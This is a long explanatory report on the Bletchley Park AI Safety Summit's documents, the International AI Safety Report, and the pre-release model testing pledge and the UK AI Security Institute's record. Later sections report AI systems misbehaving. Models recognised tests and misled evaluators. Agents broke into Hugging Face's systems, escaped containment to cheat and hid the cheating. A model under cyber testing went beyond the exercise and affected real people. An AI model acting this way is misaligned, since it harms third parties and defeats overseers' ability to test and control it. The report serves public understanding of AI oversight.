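# The Chair's Summary of the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit and what became of its commitments

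## What the UK published at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak's British government convened the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, an estate outside London. About 150 people attended, including ministers, some heads of government, company executives, academics and people from civil society groups. In *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023), the UK said it had planned for around 100 to keep the discussion small and focused. *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists 27 governments besides the UK, 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 academic and civil society organisations and seven multilateral organisations.

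The summit focused on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In November 2023 the term covered GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and its equivalents. The UK chose two kinds of risk for the meeting. One was misuse, such as getting a model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The other was loss of control, where an advanced system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

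### Five kinds of text

Between 1 and 3 November the UK published five kinds of document about the meeting. They differ in whose views they present, and much of the confusion over what participants agreed at Bletchley comes from mixing them up.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is the only document the UK published at Bletchley Park in which the countries speak for themselves, as "we". Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to it on 1 November. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety on the developers, and resolved to cooperate on research and on policies suited to each country. The Declaration is "not legally binding", as the British Foreign Policy Group, a think tank, noted in *AI Safety Summit*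 (2023), and no country promised in it to pass a law. New Zealand was on the guest list but did not join the Declaration until October 2024.

The UK government issued the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) on 2 November "in their capacity as Chair", and no participant signed it. The phrase "participants agreed" is therefore the host's description of closed discussions. Organisers kept the press out of the roundtables, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit: Day one review*. The UK distinguished levels of support with some care ("there was consensus", "many participants", "several attendees", "it was suggested"), but it seldom named who held a view, so an outsider cannot tell whether "many" included the United States or China. The UK also said that some points in the closing part were its own priorities, beyond its role as chair.

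The UK, as chair, also published two shorter statements the same day. *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) announced a scientific review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Safety Testing* (2023) reported the outcome of a session on testing new models, and this time the UK listed the governments and companies it was referring to. Both are political statements that no treaty or contract backs.

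The roundtable summaries have the least official weight of the five but some of the boldest content. Each covers one closed discussion in a page or less. The UK published eight on the first day as *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries, 1 November* (2023), and a smaller set on the second day's sessions, *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries, 2 November* (2023), on 3 November. Officials had discussed the points with each session's chair. Both sets carry a disclaimer that the UK was publishing them as chair of the summit, "not as a UK government policy document".

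### Who agreed to what

The Chair's Summary has three main outcomes, and a different group stands behind each.

The scientific report had the widest support. According to the UK government, all countries in attendance welcomed it, China included. The list under the State of the Science statement has one more name than the Declaration's, Mexico, which brings it to 29 countries and the EU. It was also the easiest thing to support. Bengio's team was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. (The review still appears, as the International AI Safety Report.)

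A much smaller group backed the statement on testing, which names Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The companies it names are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. These governments and companies recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models before and after release, though much of the statement describes what governments "plan" to do. As its own contribution, the UK launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body for testing models and researching their safety. The UK renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

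Eighteen of the countries behind the Declaration are missing from the testing statement, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and China. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent were on the guest list but are also missing from the statement. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) wrote a week after the summit that 28 governments had made a joint commitment to testing before release, and that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed it. The published list contradicts this. Tino Cuéllar then headed the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and had chaired one of the summit's roundtables. He may have followed the government's cover page for the statement, *AI Safety Summit 2023: Chair's statement – safety testing*, where the government wrote that the countries "represented at Bletchley Park" had agreed, without mentioning that most of them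 had not. In the Chair's Summary, the UK wrote more precisely of "a number of countries".

China's part in the second day is still somewhat unclear. An early report, the Inquirer's *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*, described China as absent that Thursday. The Chinese science ministry later said that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting, as Reuters reported in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). Britain had not listed him among the "like-minded" participants, and he was not in the group photograph. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said beforehand that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. The ministry declined to say why China had not agreed to the testing proposal, so it is unknown whether Britain ever offered China a place in that agreement.

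The third outcome, according to the UK, was that the participants committed to meet again. They welcomed the news that the Republic of Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and that France would host a full one in a year. They left more ambitious policies for those meetings.

### The eight roundtables

On 1 November four groups discussed risks and four discussed who should do what about them.

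François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, chaired the first roundtable, on misuse. His group judged that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for unskilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons, that the danger would grow, and that governments needed to act alongside companies' own safeguards. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the second, on unpredictable leaps in ability. His group thought that developers, who had already been surprised by their own systems, would be surprised again, and that hoped-for benefits were no reason to rush safety tests. It added that if a model anyone can download turns out to be dangerous, nobody can withdraw it.

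Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired the third roundtable, on loss of control. The group considered the systems of the day "relatively easily controlled" because they needed a human to prompt them, generally failed at planning over time towards a goal, and could do little in the real world. But it expected future models to improve in all three respects. (In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, given at a safety conference in May 2026, Teo (2026) said that AI developments had "continued to accelerate" over the past year.) The group agreed that existing models posed no existential risk. It found it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially evades human control, but it also lacked enough evidence to rule out that a future one might threaten humanity's existence.

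The group then made the most drastic suggestion in any of the eight notes. It "may be suitable" to act in the near term, with greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier development or "potentially even a pause", so that people could enjoy the existing benefits while safety research continued. The group added that the value of such a measure depends on whether governments can stop bad actors from evading it. The conclusion was hedged and non-binding, and it was drawn from an admitted lack of evidence. Even so, little of it appeared in the Chair's Summary the next day. The UK government kept loss of control among the harms that participants found "particularly pressing" but left out the pause. Some people at the summit did not consider loss of control a remote prospect. Cuéllar recalled that a well-regarded private-sector delegate expected systems with hard-to-control "rogue behaviors"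 to arrive between 2025 and 2030.

The fourth group, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, a former member of the European Parliament, discussed the effects of frontier AI on society. It held that known systems already posed an "existential threat" to democracy, human rights and equality, and that governments should begin by applying existing rules, such as those on privacy and liability. The UK, which wrote the summary as host, had by 2 November softened this claim to "suggestions" that such risks "may themselves pose an urgent threat".

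Of the four groups that discussed action, the fifth discussion's group, chaired by the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, reached the sharpest conclusions. It discussed "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, tests its models against them as they grow more capable, and commits beforehand to particular safeguards when a model crosses one. Seven companies had published safety policies on 27 October, at the UK's urging. The group acknowledged significant progress but said the policies had to develop further "in months, not years". It did not settle whether developers should be scaling up at all, though some participants thought scaling was inevitable. It insisted that company policies are "just the baseline" and do not replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate, and it wanted benchmarks from trusted outsiders such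 as the British and American safety institutes.

That is a strong statement from a session chaired by a British minister, because Sunak was arguing at the time that it was too early to legislate. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, Ana Valdivia of the Oxford Internet Institute pointed out the mismatch and thought the time for British regulation might be "potentially too late". Her example was the sixth roundtable, on national policy, chaired by Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI. Participants there denied that regulation and innovation conflict, and cited product safety laws as rules that can drive innovation.

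Cuéllar's group, the seventh, set priorities for international work over the next twelve months: a shared understanding of what frontier systems can do, coordinated safety research and evaluation, and partnerships to spread the benefits and reduce global inequality. The eighth group, led by Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, discussed what scientists should do. Its note begins, "Current models are not the answer." The group wanted new designs that are safe from the start, with off switches that nobody can remove, and it left the burden of proving safety with the companies that sell the systems.

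### What people said that week

Much of the criticism was about the guest list. Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, including Amnesty International and the Trades Union Congress, told Sunak in an open letter that he was holding a "closed door event" and had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, as Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. The list supports part of this criticism. It includes no trade union, and 20 of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told Computer Weekly that the companies' presentations of their safety policies were "a bit like school kids marking their own homework". After the first day's sessions, she wanted unions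 and "ordinary people" at the next summit.

Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, credited the UK with bringing in governments from Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and other poorer countries, but found few people from those regions outside the government delegations. They explained that non-governmental guests learned of their invitations a month or less before the event, and a British visa took three weeks on average.

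The other complaint was that the summit focused on the wrong risks. The UK held that existing international and domestic processes were the best place to address misinformation, bias and mass automation, and it did not want to duplicate them. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute replied, in the same University of Oxford collection, that researchers had spent a decade working out remedies for present harms and that the summit's narrow idea of safety effectively ignored them. In CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), a dozen civil society participants in the summit argued that enforcing existing law and building regulators now lays the groundwork for dealing with later risks, so putting frontier risks first gets the order backwards. Kamala Harris, the US vice president, tried to broaden what counts as an existential threat. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on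 the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), delivered at the American embassy in London on 1 November, she described an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked whether that was not existential for him.

Others were kinder about the summit. Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor, thought the alternative to it was "nothing at all". Schaake had signed the civil society statement, but afterwards said in *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* that the programme had in practice given a lot of room to present-day risks.

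Her account fits the discussions recorded in the Chair's Summary. The UK government noted a range of views on which risks should come first and wrote that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms do not exclude each other. In a later passage it went further, writing that participants "reiterated" the need to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. The commitments, however, focused more on frontier AI. The scientific report was to cover only frontier AI, and the testing statement covers "societal risks" only from new frontier models. For problems such as a biased hiring tool or a faulty benefits system, the UK pointed to work elsewhere, chiefly the Council of Europe's negotiations on an AI treaty. Hall and Ray suspected a political reason for this focus, since twenty-seven countries may find it easier to unite around distant and nebulous dangers than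 around election disinformation or copyright.

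## The State of the Science report

The governments at Bletchley Park asked for one report. In its statement as chair on 2 November 2023, the UK government referred throughout to "the Report" and promised to publish it before the next AI Safety Summit. The statement's only hint of anything longer-lasting was the aim to "sustain" a shared understanding of frontier AI as its capabilities increased. Sunak hinted a little more strongly at continuing work that day when he called the report "inaugural" in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

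Three months later, the UK government set the timetable in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), its rules for the project. It planned a first report in two versions, one for the second quarter of 2024 and one for the fourth. For later years, it asked officials only to "explore options". Yoshua Bengio's team published the interim version in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and the full report in January 2025, a month late. On a strict reading, the UK missed its Bletchley deadline, because only the interim version was ready for the next summit. But by February 2026 the project had produced two full reports and two shorter updates, more than anyone had promised.

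### Who controls the text

As chair, Bengio chooses the writers and senior advisers, sets the report's scope and decides its wording. An Expert Advisory Panel comments on the drafts. It has one nominee from each participating country, plus nominees from the EU, the UN and, since the 2025 edition, the OECD. If the panel members cannot agree, Bengio decides, and a member who still objects may record the objection in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report has a page for such objections, headed "Differing views". The secretariat, which recruits the writers and collates the panel's comments, is based in AISI, with more staff at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. Yi Zeng and Angela McLean, who had each chaired a roundtable at the summit, joined the first panel for China and the UK respectively. Marietje Schaake, who was also at the summit, became a senior adviser.

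Governments and companies could influence the content of *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), although the UK government declared on its page for the report that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". The American member of the panel for that edition worked at the Commerce Department and the EU's member at the European AI Office, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed drafts. These reviewers could persuade the writers but not overrule them.

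Sunak first described a different arrangement. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), a week before the summit, he proposed that a global panel of nominated experts publish the report, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Instead, the nominated experts only advise. Like the IPCC, the report's process still reviews existing research rather than producing new results, draws on experts nominated by governments, and does not tell governments what to do.

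Bengio's process differs from the IPCC's on government approval. At the IPCC, scientists write the technical chapters and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then meet the authors and approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, by consensus, before accepting the full report. One government can hold up a sentence for hours, although the authors can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters. Bengio's process has no such meeting, but a government whose nominee dislikes a sentence can get a footnote.

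IPCC approval is slow and gives governments a chance to soften the wording, but a government cannot easily disown a summary that its own delegates passed. Bengio's team can write faster and more freely, but no government has to stand by the result. Both full editions state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Sunak's comparison therefore fairly describes the aim, but the AI report lacks the procedure that gives the IPCC much of its political authority.

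### The editions

The UK published the interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, on 17 May 2024. Seventy-five experts contributed. The report sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. It acknowledged that developers understood little about how their own models worked, that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and that no known method gave strong assurance against harm.

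The first full report, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. It had 96 contributors and 298 pages, according to Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*. The writers added a discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and gave more space to AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human help. They finished writing on 5 December 2024. Between then and publication, OpenAI announced test results in which its new model, o3, beat every earlier system on several of the hardest benchmarks, so Bengio added a note at the front telling readers that AI had gained capabilities since the team finished its risk assessments.

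Later that year the team began publishing short updates between editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), appeared in October. They reported that new training methods, which reward a model for solving problems correctly step by step, had led to gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. Agents did much worse on realistic office work, and the best completed 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated small software firm. Overall employment and wages had barely changed. The second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, came out on 25 November, according to the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025).

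The second full report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was published on 3 February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. It found that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks, and that it had become harder to test models reliably before release. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in ineffective measures if they act early, or respond too late if they wait for proof. Unlike the previous edition, it covered only risks arising at the frontier and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, including some of the harms that had most concerned Schaake's roundtable in 2023.

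The United States did not back this edition. Bengio confirmed that it had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It seems to have withdrawn late. The UK government's membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* still included a Commerce Department lawyer in July 2025, and in October Bengio's team still counted 30 countries on the panel, which had 29 by February. It is unclear whether Washington objected to the content or was pulling out of international agreements generally, as it had done with the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

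The decision changed little about the report itself. An objecting government could only withdraw its name, whereas under the climate panel's rules it could have delayed the summary. Researchers at American universities still wrote and advised, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI still reviewed drafts. The loss was mainly political, because panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries and nobody now has that job in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

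### How the roundtables' judgements have aged

In 2023, Josephine Teo's roundtable thought AI systems were easy to control because they needed prompting, planned badly and could do little in the real world. Each edition of Bengio's report returned to the question of control.

The interim report, published in May 2024, agreed with the roundtable, citing "broad consensus" that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. It added that developers were trying to build systems that could act, plan and pursue goals, and that some experts thought success could lead to a loss of control. The full report, published in January 2025, noted that many companies were now investing in such agents, and Bengio listed loss of control among the risks that the results of OpenAI's o3 model might affect.

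By October 2025 the point about planning no longer held. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents which had managed only small tasks in demonstrations a year earlier could now plan and complete some multi-step projects, though unreliably and mostly in controlled settings. They reported that the length of task an AI system could complete half the time (the "50% time horizon"), measured by how long the task takes a human, had risen from 18 minutes to more than two hours within a year. They also described experiments in which models recognised that they were under test and misled their evaluators. Nearly all this evidence came from laboratories, and some researchers judged that the models were not yet good enough at such deception to cause harm in use.

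Four months later the team was more worried about the tests. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 edition that it had become more common for models to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release. They also put the length of programming task that agents could complete "reliably" at about half an hour, up from under ten minutes. (This looks like a step back from two hours, but it is a stricter standard than succeeding half the time.)

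In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A UN scientific panel, also led by Bengio, examined the breach in a brief, which it announced that September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Researchers had long held that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three came together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Two days after the announcement, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described recent cases in which agents had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating.

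Given this evidence, none of the roundtable's three reasons still holds, though its forecast of more capable models does. Its larger question, whether a system could ever substantially evade human control, is still open. People did stop the Hugging Face incident, and part of it has a simple explanation, since the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that these systems will remain controllable.

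The roundtable on misuse judged that GPT-4 already made biological weapons slightly easier to design, but six months later Bengio and his contributors found no clear evidence that AI helped anyone obtain pathogens more easily than the internet did. The evidence has since moved towards the roundtable's view. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues cited a study in which models troubleshot virology procedures better than 94% of the experts tested. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological weapon. How much the models would help a realistic attacker was still in dispute. Yi Zeng's group predicted that AI would keep surprising the people who build it, and within 14 months Bengio acknowledged that o3 had made a breakthrough on a reasoning test he had thought out of reach.

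### Objections

The o3 episode illustrates the most obvious complaint, that an annual report goes out of date too fast. Bengio conceded this in the October 2025 update, writing that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". The updates help, but both came in one autumn, after a long gap.

Others object that the report offers governments no advice. The ban on policy recommendations is probably one condition of having China, the EU and, for a time, the United States on one panel. The report still gives some general advice, though it leaves open what any law should require. IISD, a sustainable development institute, wrote that the 2026 edition "recommends layering multiple approaches" to managing risk. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a better criticism. It argues that the first full report dealt mainly with technical fixes, and that a system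 can be reliable without being safe. The 2026 edition partly addresses this. Its chapter on remedies, which replaced one called "Technical approaches to risk management", also covers institutional problems and how societies can absorb harm.

The hardest objection to answer is that the report duplicates the work of a UN panel. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members it appoints in a personal capacity. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair it. Like the Bletchley report, the panel's annual report is to assess the evidence without prescribing policy. Governments do not approve the text of either report, and the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. An Oxford proposal, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), would have let an advisory council amend and approve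 the panel's reports by a two-thirds majority to encourage political support.

The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The *Preliminary Report* chiefly warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also told governments that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, a warning similar to the "evidence dilemma" described five months earlier.

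Bengio responded to the charge of duplication in February 2026 by saying that narrowing the Bletchley report to frontier risks would make it complement the UN panel, whose seven subjects range from farming and education to human rights and child safety. This division was reasonable, and still is for the broader subjects, but the UN panel then chose loss of control, a clear frontier risk, for its first special brief. The panel also has a stronger claim to speak for the world, since the whole General Assembly appoints it. The Bletchley report started two years earlier, and its secretariat has technical staff close at hand in AISI. The UK has said that it will provide the secretariat only until the countries agree on a long-term international home.

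There is little evidence that governments have used the report to make decisions, though they have circulated it. The UK government sent the 2025 edition to the chair of a House of Commons committee and predicted in the accompanying letter that it would become "an important resource for policymakers worldwide". *International AI safety report 2026*, a page on the Australian government's website, presents that year's edition and names the Australians who contributed. French, British and Indian ministers have written forewords. These documents contain no example of a law, a budget or a regulator's decision that the report changed. There is also little reason to credit the report with the UN panel, which the UN traces to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that its members adopted in 2024.

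## The pledge to test models before release

The testing plan was more demanding for AI companies than the scientific report, because they would show a government their products before the public could use them. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped prepare the summit as Sunak's representative, explained the reasons for the plan to MPs six days after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, mostly with its own staff. Clifford doubted that a company with serious rivals would wait that long again. He also said that private firms do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them. People have since disagreed about whether the companies promised to let governments test their models before release.

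### The wording

On 2 November 2023, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to test new models before release. The UK government similarly wrote in the opening of the Chair's Summary that a number of countries and the companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release.

The wording is weaker further down, where the companies agreed that they "would support" their next models undergoing "appropriate independent evaluation and testing". A test after release would satisfy that sentence, and the independent tester would not have to be a government. In a later passage on AISI, the UK "welcomed commitments" by the companies present to cooperate with the institute so that it could test their frontier models before release. This is the most direct reference to a company promise in the summit's papers, but it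 is the UK's description of the commitments, and the UK did not reproduce them.

The Chair's Summary refers readers to the testing statement for the plan itself, but the statement, as the UK government published it, contains no pledge to test models before release. Participants "acknowledged" that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, and that developers have a responsibility to test their own systems. Governments "plan" to invest in testing and to work together. No company promises to give anyone access to its models. The statement also links each government's role in outside testing to models "developed within their countries", while preserving other governments' responsibility to protect their own citizens. Most of the companies were American, so this wording gave the US government a stronger claim to test their models than it gave the UK government.

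Clifford nevertheless told MPs that the promise was in the statement. When Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked whether the developers had agreed to provide full access, he answered that anyone who read it would see that they "agree to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing". There is no such sentence. He also said that all nine companies invited had signed up. (The statement has ten names because it lists Google and Google DeepMind separately.)

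### The deal of June 2023

Sunak had already persuaded three of the companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, to let officials test new models before release when he met their heads in Downing Street in May 2023, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June he announced that they had committed to "early or priority access" for research and safety. The phrase is vague, because early access suggests access before release, but a company could give priority access to a model already on sale. Officials had negotiated the wording but not the technical details.

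Officials first asked for the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are in effect the model itself. Having the weights lets examiners study a model's inner workings as well as its answers. The companies refused to consider it, because the weights were their most valuable property and handing them to one government would invite requests from others. Officials soon found that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. Clifford told MPs that November that the government had "not asked at this stage" for full weights. This is hard to reconcile with TIME's account of the request, unless he meant only the period after officials had dropped it.

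AISI would therefore test models on the companies' own computers, where a company that could watch the tests might adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. The companies agreed not to log AISI's tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, explained that testers worked around that limit by asking for help with a harmless virus, because a model that gives detailed laboratory advice about a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

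Clifford also told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that, as a general rule, governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public will get it. Testers would need only a chat window for a chatbot, but they would need the whole model if anyone could download and alter it. By that rule, Meta and Mistral, which release downloadable models, would have had to hand over far more than OpenAI.

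### The dispute of spring 2024

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not given AISI access to their models before release. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised the matter in a report that May, according to Computer Weekly. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, said in comments published by wired-gov that the summit had "resulted in an agreement that developers would submit new models" to AISI, and he wanted the next government to name any developers that did not. Rowe's *MPs on AI* described refusals of access as "in contravention of the agreement". Others replied that no published text committed the companies to providing access.

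The accusers had good grounds. Sunak announced an agreement, the Chair's Summary welcomed the companies' commitments, and Clifford told a parliamentary committee that the companies would work with governments on testing before they released their next models. If the companies had promised nothing, the British government gave three wrong accounts of its own summit within a week. The case against OpenAI and Anthropic also rested on the June 2023 deal.

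The companies' defenders could argue that the only text listing the companies by name contains no promise of access. They could also argue that the plan concerned the "next generation" of models, which Clifford had told MPs most industry observers expected in the summer of 2024. By April OpenAI had released improved versions of GPT-4 but no successor, so it is unclear what it had withheld. The argument about timing is weaker for Anthropic, which had released Claude 3 in March, and for Meta, which released Llama 3 in April.

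Clifford's evidence shows that one of the summit's main organisers believed the companies had agreed to testing before release, so the pledge was not a journalist's invention. He also said that it was "a non-binding agreement" and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". But he spoke for only one side of the deal, and he attributed words to the statement that it does not contain. The companies probably gave an informal assurance that nobody published in a form that outsiders could check. If so, and if Politico was right, Anthropic and Meta had fallen short of it by the end of April, while the case against OpenAI was still weak.

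### What AISI has tested

By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed two of those pre-launch tests themselves. Three people with knowledge of the matter told TIME about a third, on Google's Gemini Ultra, and two of them said it had found no significant new risks. The table compares these tests with the main models that the companies in the testing statement released in 2024.

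| Company | Main releases in 2024 | Tested before launch, according to TIME |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Google DeepMind | Gemini Ultra (February), Gemini 1.5 Pro (February), Gemini 2.0 Flash (December) | Gemini Ultra |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 (March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (May), o1 (preview in September, full version in December) | o1 |
| Meta | Llama 3 (April), Llama 3.1 (July) | None named |
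| Mistral AI | Mistral Large (February), Mistral Large 2 (July) | None named |
| xAI | Grok-1.5 (March), Grok-2 (August) | None named |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2.5 (March) | None named |
| Microsoft | Phi-3 (April), Phi-4 (December) | None named |
| Amazon | Nova (December) | None named |

AISI may have tested some of the models that have a gap in the last column. The press did not report the Gemini Ultra test for nearly a year, and AISI often keeps its results private, citing security and intellectual property. Still, six of the nine companies have no confirmed test before launch in the year when the tests were supposed to begin. The gap matters little for Microsoft's Phi models, which were small and hardly at the frontier, but it matters more for Llama 3.1, because Meta let anyone download it.

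Even after completing a test, AISI can identify dangers but cannot certify a model as safe, because the science, Irving said, was "not strong enough" to rule out all risks. AISI also had no power to act on its findings. In joint tests with its American counterpart, it found that people could "routinely" get round the safeguards on a version of Claude. In January 2025 TIME judged that AISI had yet to prove it could use its tests to make AI systems safer.

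Some evidence of that came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 after fixing weaknesses that AISI had found in it. By late 2026, AISI had identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). But 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in August 2025 of breaking its safety promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had launched in March. They based the accusation on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies had made in Seoul in 2024. These put the companies' promises in writing, so critics no longer needed to argue about what was agreed at Bletchley.

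AISI's remit had narrowed in the meantime. At Bletchley the UK said the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. When ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would focus on serious risks with security implications and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

AISI's access to some models had become deeper. In 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards off, which reveals more of what a model can do than testing it through a public chat window. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one set of tests that went wrong. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and had left the model's internet connection on, which was normal practice at AISI then. In nine of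 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report on the incident in August and no longer leaves the connection on by default.

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) includes tests of three OpenAI models with cyber safeguards off: the two in its title and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its summary does not date the tests, so it does not confirm that they took place before release.

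### Washington goes first

The governments at Bletchley had also planned to work towards shared methods and standards, and to share test results with countries where a model would be used, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Britain and the United States signed a partnership on testing in April 2024, and in San Francisco that November, nine countries and the EU launched an international network of institutes. The clearest success is in methods. AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes, including the American one, have adopted it. Few test results are public, so it is harder to tell how many the governments exchange.

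Meanwhile, the United States had its own institute sign agreements for access to models before release, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In September 2026, Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1, a model then available only to a group of American organisations. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of Anthropic's models, though it was at least the second if Politico's 2024 report was right. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models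 from AISI until American agencies had tested them, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The two companies had already launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

A senior American official explained the policy by saying "they're American companies". The testing statement partly supports that reason because it ties outside testing to the country where a model is developed. But it also provides for governments to work together and share results, and an ally that must wait until after launch cannot test a model before release.

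On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption began earlier for Anthropic, which had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September.

### Whether to legislate

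The UK government recorded a suggestion by several Bletchley participants that the existing voluntary commitments would need "a legal or regulatory footing in due course". Someone also proposed that governments treat a model as dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, and require it to pass "gates" before release. Sunak's government nevertheless proposed no AI bill that autumn. Emran Mian, a senior official, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that there was no evidence yet that regulators lacked the powers they needed.

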